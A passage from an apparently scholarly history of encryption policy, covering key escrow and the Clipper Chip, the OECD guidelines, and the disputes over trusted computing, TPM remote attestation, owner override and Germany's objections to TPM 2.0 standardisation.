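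An argument Diffie made about Clipper also applies to key recovery. A well-designed encrypting phone creates a key for one call and then destroys it, so a thief can't steal it later. A recovery scheme must preserve a way to recover that key. Moving the keys from a federal agency to a private company may reduce the risk of government abuse, but the company still has to protect a store of secrets that the phone would not otherwise need.

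### Why a buyer abroad would refuse

If a German engineering company had bought Clipper phones in 1994, two US government agencies would have held the components of its keys. The safeguards the administration advertised to Americans would have done little to protect it. The NSA told the National Research Council that its access to escrowed keys would be "tied to collection against legitimate foreign intelligence targets". A foreign company could be such a target, and it had no vote or constitutional rights in the United States.

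Officials also told the Council that Clipper was more or less irrelevant to foreign intelligence. But buyers abroad could not check this, and the President's directive had called the export of encryption a threat to American intelligence gathering. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that no company would keep trade secrets in a vault to which a foreign government had the key. In May 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired a hearing on Clipper, questioned its value across borders if foreign governments and networks would not use it, according to a record kept by Elon University.

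Foreign buyers had other choices. In June 1993 an American software trade association that opposed export controls counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones, though it did not measure their quality or sales. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee also found that business customers abroad insisted on encryption, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli suppliers had benefited from American restrictions.

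Baker has suggested that products sold in Turkey could have had their keys escrowed there, under the authority of Turkish courts, which might have satisfied foreign customers. He says that nobody examined the industry's claim about lost sales closely enough to test such ideas. Local escrow would have removed the most obvious objection, but for calls between Turkey and the United States, the two governments would have had to agree on which country's officials could obtain the key. Buyers would also have had to believe that the American manufacturer had kept no copy of the keys.

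### The OECD guidelines

The administration sought international agreement on key escrow at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a body of 29 mostly wealthy democracies. OECD recommendations are not binding, but the Cato Institute expected Congress to accept escrow more readily if other governments had endorsed it there.

France and Britain supported the American proposal. Statewatch's *EU*, a report from a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, explains that France already permitted only encryption whose keys could be passed to the police. Britain was consulting on a plan to license "trusted third parties" to hold keys and to make it a crime to use unlicensed encryption. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed the proposal. British support weakened after the Labour Party took office in May 1997.

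By then the OECD had adopted its *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, on 27 March 1997. Under Principle 6, on lawful access, a country's policies "may allow lawful access to plaintext, or cryptographic keys, of encrypted data", but they "must respect the other principles contained in the guidelines to the greatest extent possible". The guidelines add that the principle should not be interpreted "as implying that governments should, or should not ..." to allow such access.

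Both supporters and opponents of escrow could cite this text. Governments that wanted escrow could point to the permission and to a later sentence suggesting that key management systems might balance the interests of users and the police. Opponents could point to the other principles, which give users a right to choose their encryption within the law, leave its development to the market, and ask governments to avoid unjustified obstacles to trade. *International Cryptography Policy* (1998), from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reported that the leading democracies had "rejected key escrow", and Statewatch used the same verb. That word is too strong, because the OECD left each country free to adopt escrow. The neutral text was still a defeat for the United States, which had wanted an endorsement.

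The guidelines were less neutral about keys that prove identity or protect data from alteration, which they said officials should not obtain without the owner's consent. The distinction matters because someone with a decryption key can read the owner's messages, while someone with a signing key can forge them.

In October 1997 the European Commission went further than the OECD and rejected escrow explicitly. It argued that people who feared monitoring might stay away from electronic commerce.

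### Which explanation fits best

Jarvis and Martin conclude that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign sales contributed most to ending the policy. McConnell called industry the strongest voice. Dorothy Denning, Clipper's best-known academic defender, thought industry had perhaps played the largest part. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that the scheme could not work if companies did not want it to. Their accounts are good evidence because all three had worked for the government or supported its policy. But the evidence is limited, since only about a fifth of the 55 people approached agreed to an interview, and they were recalling events from more than two decades earlier.

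Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed and thought court rulings mattered most. In the best-known case, a federal judge in California held that source code was protected speech and that the export rules restricted it unconstitutionally. But a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar challenge, and the government was appealing the California ruling. McConnell also says these cases were never described as important in the policy papers his committee sent to the President.

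None of the interviewees named Blaze's discovery as the decisive cause, and Jarvis and Martin point out that escrow remained government policy for years afterwards. Their argument is stronger for escrow in general than for Clipper, because the administration retreated from the chip within weeks of the news about the flaw, though opposition was already strong by then. The flaw may have helped to end Clipper without discrediting escrow in general.

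Rival products had a similarly indirect effect. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program that spread around the world in the early 1990s, offered strong protection without escrow, but even its admirers found it very hard to use. McConnell remembers it as a minor factor in policy discussions. The growing number of foreign commercial products mattered more, because it supported the industry's warning that customers would buy elsewhere.

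Congress did not end the policy either. Members introduced bills to promote escrow and bills to lift controls on encryption, but none of the main ones became law. The deadlock still hurt the administration because, without a law, it could not make escrow compulsory when too few people chose it voluntarily.

The industry's objection and the lack of an international agreement are best treated as one explanation for the rejection of escrow. Companies said that foreign customers would refuse escrowed products. The administration's best reply would have been that a group of governments would accept them, but it could not say this after the OECD and the European Commission declined to support escrow. In the 1993 comments, only 28 individuals had raised foreign sales, compared with about 200 who wrote about rights or secrecy. Privacy campaigners made the opposition large, but McConnell recalls that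 officials were more receptive to the commercial argument. Baker thinks the companies and the campaigners succeeded because they worked together.

The policy faded gradually. Jarvis and Martin date its end to around late 1997, but Camilletti described the FBI as still seeking key recovery in May 1998. According to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories), the administration had relaxed export controls and stopped trying to control domestic encryption by the turn of the millennium.

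Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA, having lost the public argument, may have put more effort into secret access. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator included in an international standard. The link to the defeat of escrow is conjecture, but the damage abroad is better established. *The Effect of Encryption on Lawful Access to Communications and Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Snowden's revelations hurt the credibility of American technology companies overseas. Foreign buyers now had reason to worry about hidden access as well as openly announced schemes such as key escrow.

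## Trusted computing: remote attestation and the dispute over owner control

While the US government was giving up on key escrow, the computer industry began building security functions into ordinary PCs. The new dispute was about whether a computer should be able to prove facts to outsiders that its owner would rather hide. Unlike with key escrow, nobody proposed storing the owner's keys with officials.

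### Intel's serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III, its forthcoming PC processor, would contain a unique serial number. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, explains that any program could read the number with a machine instruction, which returned 32 bits identifying the type of processor and 64 bits unique to the chip. Intel expected companies to use the number to keep track of their machines, and websites to use it to make transactions more secure.

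The number was weak evidence of identity because the chip did not sign it. A website had to trust the software that sent the number, and anyone who had seen a number could send it again. The number was better suited to tracking people. Jason Catlett of Junkbusters, a privacy lobby group, compared it to the Social Security numbers that credit bureaus use to link their records, according to *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products*. Junkbusters and EPIC organised the boycott. The Newtown Bee, an American local newspaper, reported that an Arizona legislator planned a bill to ban sales of the chip in the state.

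Intel gave way, first promising software for turning the number off and then saying that the number would stay off until the user turned it on. CNNMoney's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that by mid-February many makers of consumer PCs were shipping them with the number off. Intel thought this precaution unnecessary for corporate machines, and Catlett's group accused the company of deceiving the public. An Intel manager conceded to Computerworld New Zealand that malicious people could hack the control software.

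According to an English summary of Chinese commentary hosted by FAS, an American science-policy group, China's Ministry of Information Industry ordered Chinese manufacturers to disable the serial number, but also called for inspections of all such products and barred government computers with Pentium III chips from connecting directly to the internet. An Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the company could still sell to the Chinese government if the function was disabled. The European Parliament considered legal measures against the chips, according to a later blog post, *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999*.

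In 2000 an Intel source told reporters that the company would leave the serial number out of its next processor, because the security benefits did not make up for the damage to its reputation. Intel also dropped planned hardware support for digital certificates.

### How a TPM measures a computer

By then Intel had joined Microsoft, IBM and others in the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which published its first specification in 2000. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the work in 2003. Its main product was the TPM, a small security chip on the computer's motherboard.

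The TPM's designers wanted to address a weakness in antivirus software, which malware can disable once it gains the same privileges. The computer therefore needs somewhere outside its main memory to record what software has run. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that the chip also had to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. The result was a passive component that responds to commands but does not run the computer's programs or decide which ones may start.

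Each TPM has a unique key pair, the endorsement key, which lets its manufacturer vouch for the chip, much as NVIDIA does for the H100.

The TPM also has Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which summarise the software that has started. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only submit a measurement, meaning the hash of a program or setting, and the TPM then combines this with what the register already holds:

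new register = H(old register || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before starting that program. The first program belongs to the root of trust, so the manufacturer has to protect it against any change.

For example, an employer's server might admit laptops only if they have started with approved software. The toy hash function used here joins two two-digit numbers into one four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. The boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, is genuine in the third column, but malware has altered it in the last column, changing its measurement from 58 to 59.

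| Program measured | Measurement | Register, genuine laptop | Register, altered laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 31 | H(0031) = 31 | H(0031) = 31 |
| Boot loader | 58, or 59 if altered | H(3158) = 54 | H(3159) = 55 |
| Operating system | 12 | H(5412) = 77 | H(5512) = 80 |

When a laptop asks for access, the server sends a nonce, or one-time number. The TPM hashes the nonce together with its register values and signs the result with an identity key reserved for this purpose, producing a signed report called a quote. The server expects 77, but the altered laptop can produce a valid signature only for 80, so the server refuses access even though the laptop's operating system is unchanged.

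The altered boot loader cannot undo its own measurement, because the firmware submitted it before the boot loader ran. But the boot loader could submit a false measurement of the operating system. With the toy function, it could submit 09 instead of 12, and the register would then hold H(5509) = 77, the approved value. A real hash function prevents this, because nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that brings the register to a chosen value.

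The same registers control sealed storage, in which the TPM encrypts data and decrypts it only when the registers hold specified values. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, seals its key this way, so malware that changes the boot loader cannot obtain the key. Sealing works without an outside party, unlike a quote, which is useful only to someone who will act on it.

The register value does not show who changed the software or why. The server would receive 80 whether a thief had altered the boot loader or the laptop's owner had deliberately installed a different one. Most objections to trusted computing began with the case of owners changing their own software.

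### Palladium and its critics

In 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious project, Palladium, later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. Palladium would create a protected area beside ordinary Windows, where programs could run without interference from other software or even the operating system. This required new processors, graphics hardware and keyboard connections as well as a security chip. According to notes from a meeting at Microsoft, circulated as *Palladium summary?*, the idea dates to 1997, when Peter Biddle of Microsoft began thinking about how to protect his data on someone else's computer.

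Film studios and record companies had the same problem, so critics expected them to use the technology for digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what customers can do with films and music they have bought. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge and a co-author of the 1997 report against key recovery, thought the more important effects would be on competition. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) gives the example of a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office. If a thousand clients have sent it documents that only approved software can open, the firm needs permission from each of them before it can switch, in addition to converting its old files and retraining its staff. Anderson also cites a rule of thumb from economics that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to leave. On that view, Microsoft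 could profit from trusted computing by making it more expensive to leave Office, even if it sold no films.

Anderson also warned that whoever controlled the approval of software and documents would have great power. A software company might make every trusted PC reject files created with a pirated program, which would put pressure on Chinese users even if they kept their old computers. Courts and secret police might use the same mechanism to suppress documents. At a meeting in Berlin, he imagined an American president in 2010 with one button that launches missiles at China and "another that turns off all the PCs in China". He said this was only a slight exaggeration.

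Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected on principle. Free software gives its users the right to study and change it, and *Can You Trust Your Computer?* argues that a computer should take orders from its owner. Stallman called the plan "treacherous computing" because the chip would keep keys secret from the owner while programs downloaded and imposed new rules. He expected e-mails that erased themselves before anyone could use them as evidence of wrongdoing, and feared that free operating systems might stop working. He also doubted that people could protect themselves by refusing individually, since many would give in once they needed a trusted computer to read other people's documents.

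The most precise criticism came from Seth Schoen, the EFF's staff technologist. His *Trusted Computing* (2003) accepts that all the main features could improve security, and rejects the common belief that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved programs. He objected to remote attestation. Some banks then told customers to use Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank could not tell. Schoen considered this inability to identify software valuable because it had let people choose their own programs and had let programmers build rival products such as Samba, a free program that behaves like a Windows file server. If Microsoft's software could require a truthful quote, it could refuse to communicate with Samba.

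*EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen 2004) argues that attestation changes who pays for compatibility. The Samba developers had made their program compatible without needing Microsoft's help. With attestation, someone on Microsoft's side would first have to examine Samba and approve its hash, and would have little reason to spend money on that. Even a company acting entirely in good faith would probably approve the most common software and neglect the rest.

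### The industry's replies

In October 2002, David Safford of IBM Research answered an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford 2002), stressing that he spoke only for himself. He complained that the critics had confused the TCPA chip with Palladium and DRM, and had presented speculation as fact. He wrote that the chip did not supervise the computer, and that the specification contained no list of approved hardware or banned serial numbers. Owners could switch the chip off, and could unplug IBM's version. Safford opposed DRM, but thought it absurd to condemn a security tool because someone might misuse it, just as it had been wrong to condemn encryption because terrorists might use it.

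Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's August 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor. That version still says the operating system would check for approved hardware and revoked serial numbers. But Safford's corrections do not answer Schoen, who assumes only a passive chip and a server that refuses service.

Microsoft made similar points about Palladium. In *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium*, Biddle (2002) replied to Adam Back, a cryptographer who had compared the shift in power to the Clipper Chip. According to Biddle, anyone could write programs for the protected area, Microsoft would not hold the root keys, and the owner would keep control of the machine. He said a remote service could identify the program it was dealing with, but could not find out what else was running. He acknowledged that part of the disagreement was about Microsoft's intentions, which people could judge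 only over time.

In a technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) promised never to add a backdoor voluntarily and to publish the source code of the trusted software for review. It also said it planned no mandatory key escrow. Publishing the code would have helped reviewers check the software, but not the hardware. Schoen pointed out that a badly or dishonestly made security chip could leak secrets inside its signed reports, and that owners had no obvious way to check. Biddle left the robustness of the hardware to its manufacturers.

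The Trusted Computing Group responded with a set of design principles. The group called coercion to use the TPM "not an appropriate use of the TCG technology", according to a review of the principles by Stanford CIS (2005), a law school research centre. It admitted that it could do little to stop a manufacturer who ignored this. Anderson thought the group should have held the patents and licensed them on condition of good behaviour, but the Stanford reviewer doubted that its members would have agreed to pool them.

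An earlier draft had also made a large exception for coercion where appropriate, and suggested that a bank might soon become insolvent if it did not insist on attestation. Schoen replied that banks were managing without it, and that most companies describe their controversial decisions as necessary to stay in business.

### Why owner override defeats attestation

Schoen also proposed a remedy, which he called owner override. An early version appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). The version in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* would let a physically present owner order the TPM to sign a quote containing register values of the owner's choice. Malware could not give this order remotely. In the earlier example, an owner who had replaced the boot loader could have the TPM report 77 instead of 80.

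| What happened to the software | Ordinary quote | Quote with owner override |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed it | Matches | Matches |
| Malware changed it | Does not match | Does not match |
| The owner changed it and does not mind saying so | Does not match | Does not match |
| The owner changed it and wants to hide this | Does not match | Matches |

Only the last row differs. The difference does not matter to people who want to know whether malware has infected their own computer. An employer that owns its staff's laptops also loses nothing, because only the employer could use the override. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* therefore praised the proposal for keeping most of the security benefits while removing most of the harm.

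However, the last row is the reason someone who distrusts the owner would ask for a quote. Suppose a service believes that a fifth of its users have changed their software and want to hide it. With ordinary attestation, none of these users can produce a matching quote, so a match removes the doubt, provided the chip is sound. With owner override, they all can, so after receiving a match the service should still believe there is a one in five chance that the software was changed. The signature proves that a real TPM produced the quote, but the quote's content is no more reliable than the owner's own statement.

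Schoen understood this and regarded it as the purpose of the proposal. He wanted attestation to depend on trust in the owner. He listed what people would lose, including protection against cheating in online games and the ability to rely on calculations done on strangers' computers, and thought the proposal was worth these losses. TCG members objected that companies might want to hold each other to commitments, for instance when sharing trade secrets under a contract, and that an override would let one company break its commitment without the other noticing.

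No redesign of the override can fully satisfy both sides. If owners can make the hardware give a false report, outsiders who distrust them cannot rely on it, but if they can't, outsiders can require a truthful report as a condition of access to a service. This conflict applies directly to AI chips, because the buyers an export rule is meant to catch have the most reason to use an override.

Removing the override is not enough to make a report credible, though. Safford said that the TCPA chip was meant to protect the owner's data from outside attacks, and that its designers had not tried to make it resist physical attacks by the owner. Microsoft said much the same about Palladium. A determined owner with good equipment could therefore extract the key and use it to create an unofficial override. Critics objected to the early TPM because it withheld control from owners, but it still gave distrustful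 outsiders only modest assurance.

Some proposals aimed to limit the damage while keeping the reports truthful. Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, suggested regulating what recipients do with the reports. Under his rule, a service could refuse a program for security reasons but not to exclude a competitor. Bechtold admitted that companies could disguise one motive as the other, and that such a law was unlikely in the United States. He also noted that owner override might fail to prevent lock-in, because instead of a quote, a service could demand a secret sealed to one approved program.

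In his 2004 comments, Schoen suggested two ways to restrict who can check a quote. One would let only designated organisations verify a particular TPM, after some deliberate step outside the computer network. The other, "slow attestation", would make each signature slow to verify, so that a company could check a few business partners but not millions of customers. He had no detailed mechanism for the first idea, and the second would work only if there was no easier way to learn what software the computer was running. Still, both ideas separate whether a report is true from who may demand it, which makes them more useful than owner override for a rule that has to bind the owner.

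### Opt-in and anonymity

The industry instead made concessions on participation and privacy. Its main promise was that trusted computing would be opt-in. MCPmag's *Security Advisor* (2003) reported that Palladium systems would ship with the features turned off. TPM owners could also disable the chip or decline individual attestation requests.

*EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (Schoen, 2003), written about a related Intel technology, replies that people can lose control even under an opt-in system. They may refuse to provide an attestation quote, but a service may then refuse to deal with them. Schoen later compared this kind of control to owning a computer that one may switch on or off but not modify.

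The promise also depended on who counted as the owner. TCG gave more power to the owner than to the user, which makes sense when an employer lends a laptop to an employee. But Stanford CIS pointed out that a mobile phone company might claim to be the owner of its customers' phones, leaving the people who had paid for them with only a user's power.

An endorsement key is as unique as a serial number, so the designers had to protect users' privacy to avoid repeating the Pentium III affair. Their first solution was the privacy certification authority. The TPM creates a new identity key, and the authority checks the endorsement key and certifies that the new key belongs to a genuine TPM, without saying which one. Websites see only the new key, and the owner can use a different identity key, and even a different authority, for each website. But each authority knows which TPM is behind the keys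 it has certified, so Back objected that users had to trust the authority not to track them or share its records.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) removes the need for that trust. The TPM creates a secret number, and an issuer, such as the manufacturer, signs it once without seeing it. To attest, the TPM proves mathematically that it holds a number with a valid signature, without revealing either. The issuer cannot recognise the TPM later, even if it compares records with every website.

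The TPM also sends a pseudonym, N = B^f mod p, where p is a large prime and B is a base value. If B is random each time, nobody can link two visits. If the website fixes B, the TPM keeps one pseudonym there and has a different one elsewhere, so the site can notice suspicious activity by a single TPM. If someone extracts f from a TPM and publishes it, websites can compute B^f mod p and reject any quote with that pseudonym.

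DAA lets a chip prove it is genuine without identifying itself. But it does not settle the dispute about owner control, because a service can still exclude unapproved software without knowing whose computer is running it. For this reason, Schoen called anonymous attestation a second-best solution and thought it better not to demand attestations from the public.

### How the TPM spread

Neither owner override nor a boycott stopped the TPM. By 2009 about 100 million existed, mostly in expensive laptops. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the specification in *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009). However, the German government had reservations about the technology, and China was developing a national counterpart, the TCM. In November 2013 a report to the US President recommended universal adoption, including in phones and tablets, according to *A Practical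 Guide to TPM 2.0*.

For years many owners had a TPM but didn't use it. Osborn and Challener blame ambiguous specifications, inflexible rules for using keys, and dependence on particular algorithms. American export rules had contributed to that dependence. Exporters of chips with symmetric encryption had to keep records, so the designers had avoided symmetric encryption and accepted awkward workarounds. TPM 2.0, a thorough revision, allowed many different algorithms.

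Microsoft then made the chip hard to avoid. It announced that computers submitted for Windows certification after 1 January 2015 would need TPM 2.0, and Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires it. Palladium never shipped as planned. The TPM spread mainly as a way to protect disk encryption and passwords, and the critics had few objections to those uses. Remote attestation came with a chip that buyers needed for something else, so they did not have to accept it as a separate product.

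### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The security chip would move into the main processor (Anderson) | Correct for many PCs, which now run the TPM's functions there |
| By 2008, turning trusted computing off might cost users too much (Anderson) | Wrong about the date, though Windows 11 now officially requires a TPM |
| Governments and companies would use it to delete documents or disable a country's PCs (Anderson) | Has not happened through the TPM |
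| Film and music companies would use it to enforce DRM (Anderson, Stallman) | Not through the TPM as of 2015, by Stallman's own account; they used other methods |
| Free operating systems might not run (Stallman) | Wrong for most PCs, but right for some phones and other locked devices |
| Services would refuse customers with unapproved software (Schoen) | Correct on Android phones |

Stallman has revised his view twice. In 2015 he judged the TPM a "total failure" as a platform for DRM and saw no immediate reason to keep it out of computers. By 2022 he considered the threat real, because TPM 2.0 could support remote attestation and Google was already using attestation on phones. Google's service checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, so some banking apps do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. This closely resembles Schoen's example of a bank that insists on a particular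 browser, except that customers can no longer disguise their choice of software.

The prediction probably came true on phones first because phones are more uniform than PCs. A PC owner can combine many versions of firmware, drivers and operating systems, and each combination may produce different register values. Someone has to decide which values to accept, which is the burden Schoen had identified. On a phone, one company can approve a short list of official systems. Data-centre AI chips are more like phones because one designer signs the firmware and publishes the correct hashes.

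Concerns about stored keys have also returned. In January 2026 the GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity*, a list of complaints about commercial software, objected that Windows sends disk-encryption keys to Microsoft, which cannot then refuse to give them to the FBI. Windows, not the TPM, sends these keys as a backup. Police can use the copies much as they would use escrowed keys, even though Microsoft had truthfully said in 2003 that it planned no mandatory escrow.

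## How the TPM became an international standard over German objections

Campaigners and programmers led the early opposition to trusted computing, but some governments also had doubts. Germany raised detailed objections for a decade, although it was an American ally and had a stake in the technology through the German chipmaker Infineon, which sat on the TCG's board alongside Microsoft, Intel and IBM. Like Schoen and Stallman, German officials asked who would control the machine, but they also had leverage because their government bought many computers and Germany had a vote on international standards.

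### What Germany asked for

The government told the German parliament, the Bundestag, that its information security office (BSI) had set up a 17-person project group on the TPM and Palladium in August 2002. In 2004 the interior and economics ministries published comments on both technologies, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2004) summarised. The ministries wanted a hardware switch for turning the chip off, but they did not endorse owner override. They also wanted owners to be able to move the keys they needed for software, data and online services to another machine. To protect privacy, they called for competing certification authorities under government supervision and for zero-knowledge certification, which uses the kind of mathematics behind Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA). They asked the TCG to waive licence fees for non-commercial open-source projects.

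The German objections were not an attempt to keep the technology out. In *Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie*, a 2008 study for the economics ministry, Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues ranked Germany among the leading countries in the field, with 80 to 150 specialists and public funding for an open security platform. They warned against investing too early, but also against waiting until foreign companies had taken the market. They suggested that public contracts could require suppliers to deactivate trusted computing components before delivery.

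A second government paper followed in 2007. In its 2014 comments on TPM 2.0 (*Template for comments and secretariat observations*), Germany described the 2004 and 2007 papers as statements of broad political and technical principles, and accepted that the original TPM 1.2 specifications were consistent with them.

The third paper, dated August 2012, was more explicit and also covered Secure Boot, a firmware function that checks a boot loader's signature before running it. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which had campaigned for several of the paper's demands, quotes the main ones in a press release (FSFE (2012)). Under these demands, device owners must have complete control of the security systems in their devices, and may hand that control to others only by informed consent. Manufacturers must deliver the systems switched off, and owners must also be able to switch them off later without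 harming any hardware or software that does not use trusted computing. This last condition only partly addresses Schoen's worry about services that turn away anyone who refuses attestation, because a service that uses trusted computing could still turn them away.

In July 2013 Kirschner (2013), the foundation's German coordinator, wrote to a federal minister that he had seen no reaction from manufacturers.

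The BSI responded the next month, after the newspaper Zeit Online reported on internal documents from the economics ministry, one of which called trusted computing in its new form unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure. The BSI stated that using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 meant a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware, and that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. Reuters (2013) noted that the BSI did not specify how the loss of control could occur. The TCG declined to discuss the specific claims with Reuters, but it and Microsoft gave fuller statements to the trade magazine Redmondmag (*German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0*, 2013).

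### The comments of October 2014

The TCG submitted TPM 2.0 for international standardisation in 2014, to replace the 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 11889. In comments dated 8 October, Germany asked for the draft to be withdrawn. The form's column for official replies is blank, so the 2013 statements are the closest to an answer on several points.

Germany's first objection was that a TPM 2.0 is already on when the buyer receives the computer, and that firmware and operating systems can use it immediately. The 2009 standard had listed "Opt-In" among the chip's components, and in 2005 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had advised vendors to let users choose whether to turn the chip on. Microsoft replied that most people accept default settings, so a chip that arrives switched off leaves them less secure. The NSA made a similar case in the TCG's *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*,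 which criticizes vendors for applying the opt-in policy inconsistently.

Microsoft was probably right about how people treat defaults. But the NSA was a poor advocate in Germany in 2013, soon after Snowden's disclosures. The Berlin computer scientist Rüdiger Weis was then calling the TPM a dream for the agency. In *Condemning and Defeating Surveillance Through Open Security Standards* (2015), the Trusted Computing Group condemned mass surveillance and cited its own design principles, which it had earlier admitted it could do little to enforce.

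The second objection was that owners could not switch the chip off completely, and so could not stop software from using it to create, store or delete keys. The draft let each computer's manufacturer decide whether anyone could disable the TPM, and how. The TCG told Redmondmag that opting in and out had "always been included" in its specifications, and Microsoft pointed out that PC makers could sell machines with the TPM disabled. Neither reply answers the objection, because owners cannot rely on an option that the manufacturer may leave out. The German government could require the option in its contracts, which an ordinary customer could not do.

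The third objection, about control of the keys, was the most serious. TPM 2.0 sorts its keys into separate hierarchies, each with its own authorisation value, which works like a password.

| Hierarchy | Who normally holds the password | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The computer's firmware | Protecting the firmware and its settings |
| Storage | The owner, usually through the operating system | Disk encryption and other user keys |
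| Endorsement | The owner, usually through the operating system | Proving that the TPM is genuine |

The German comments object that owners have no control over some of these hierarchies, and that firmware or the operating system can override owners in the others. If the firmware clears the TPM, for example, the keys in the storage hierarchy stop working, and a disk that depends on them stays locked unless the owner has kept a recovery key. Under the draft, the operating system was also expected to manage the passwords for the owner, but the draft did not specify who must hold them. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. The comments question whether a computer built around TPM 2.0 could be compatible with that right, and warn that government systems might come under "alien control".

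According to the German comments, the TCG's main reason for the redesign was to let corporate IT departments manage their computers remotely. The Germans found this implausible because those departments already act for the owner and so did not need a chip that took control away from owners. Microsoft had said in 2013 that users could clear the TPM and let another operating system take it over. Clearing the TPM helps someone who wants to replace Windows, but it leaves the firmware in control of the platform hierarchy. A separate platform hierarchy still has a security purpose, because firmware needs some protection from malware that has captured the owner's password. The German objection is strongest where the owner also has no control over the firmware.

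Fourth, the draft made DAA optional. Germany had asked for this kind of certification in 2004, and TPM 1.2 offered it to some extent, so Germany was losing a concession. Buyers and software developers could no longer assume that a chip sold as a TPM supported DAA. When the TCG announced the new standard, it still said that the chip "anonymously reports" on the software a computer has loaded, but without DAA that anonymity depends on trusting a certification authority.

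All four complaints stem partly from the breadth of the new specification, which the TCG calls a library. A chip can comply without implementing every command, and separate documents list the commands a PC or a phone needs. The TCG wanted one set of commands for everything from servers to household devices. Germany objected that a compliant TPM might lack commands its owner needs to control it. As a compromise, it suggested separate profiles for different kinds of device, including at least one that would give general-purpose computers guarantees as strong as those of TPM 1.2. Independent laboratories could then certify products against that profile, so buyers would know which guarantees they were getting and the library would stay flexible.

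### The fast track

Germany's last major complaint concerned procedure. The TCG used a route for "publicly available specifications", which lets an outside consortium submit a finished document to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. OASIS, another industry consortium, explained to its members while preparing a different submission that the ballot goes to all of JTC 1 rather than to SC 27, the subcommittee of security experts. It added that it would not accept substantive technical changes, because its members had already approved the work.

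The fast track suits a small update better than a redesign. Germany said that TPM 2.0 was much more complex than the 2009 edition and that the fast track gave national bodies no proper chance to have their concerns addressed. It also said that the five-year review of the old edition had never taken place, and that the TCG had neither cooperated openly with SC 27 nor properly considered critical comments. Germany wanted JTC 1 to reconsider the TCG's right to use the fast track.

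One German committee asked for a new discussion of its 2012 technical comments, to clarify whether the TCG had taken them into account. This suggests that the Germans were not certain how much the TCG had ignored. By contrast, Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) describes an open public review with "complete transparency". Both accounts could be accurate, since a consortium can let outsiders read and comment on a draft without being obliged to change it.

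Germany preferred to keep the 2009 standard in force and treat TPM 2.0 as a separate project. It feared that if TPM 2.0 replaced it, products certified under the old standard might no longer count as state of the art, even though only the old standard met the German government's requirements.

### Algorithm agility

The 2009 standard lists a "SHA-1 Engine", a component for one specific hash function, so a serious weakness in SHA-1 would have required a new chip design. TPM 2.0 allows different cryptographic algorithms within the same standard, a feature called algorithm agility. Each key, signature and measurement has a label identifying its algorithm.

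The rule for updating a register is unchanged, except that the chip can now use any supported hash function. A chip may keep several sets of registers side by side, for instance one using SHA-256, a widely used international standard, and one using SM3, the Chinese state-approved hash:

register A = SHA-256(old register A || SHA-256 hash of the program)

register B = SM3(old register B || SM3 hash of the program)

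An American bank could then ask the chip for a signed report on register A, and a Chinese ministry could ask the same chip for one on register B, signed with China's SM2 algorithm. Both would use the same commands with different cryptographic algorithms.

Microsoft said this design makes it easier to abandon an algorithm when someone finds a major weakness, and lets the TPM support additional public algorithms where the market wants them. The ability to add algorithms opened the standard to China's SM algorithms. In May 2016 the TCG and a working group of China's information security standards committee held a joint conference in Beijing. The conference programme, Trusted Computing Group's *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016), includes a talk on support for the SM algorithms in ISO/IEC 11889 by a director of NationZ, a Chinese technology company, and another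 on the use of TPM 2.0 in NeoKylin, a Chinese operating system.

Agility lets countries share a design without having to trust each other's chips. A bank needs software that supports SM2 to check an SM2 signature, and it still has to decide whether to trust the certificate from the chip's manufacturer.

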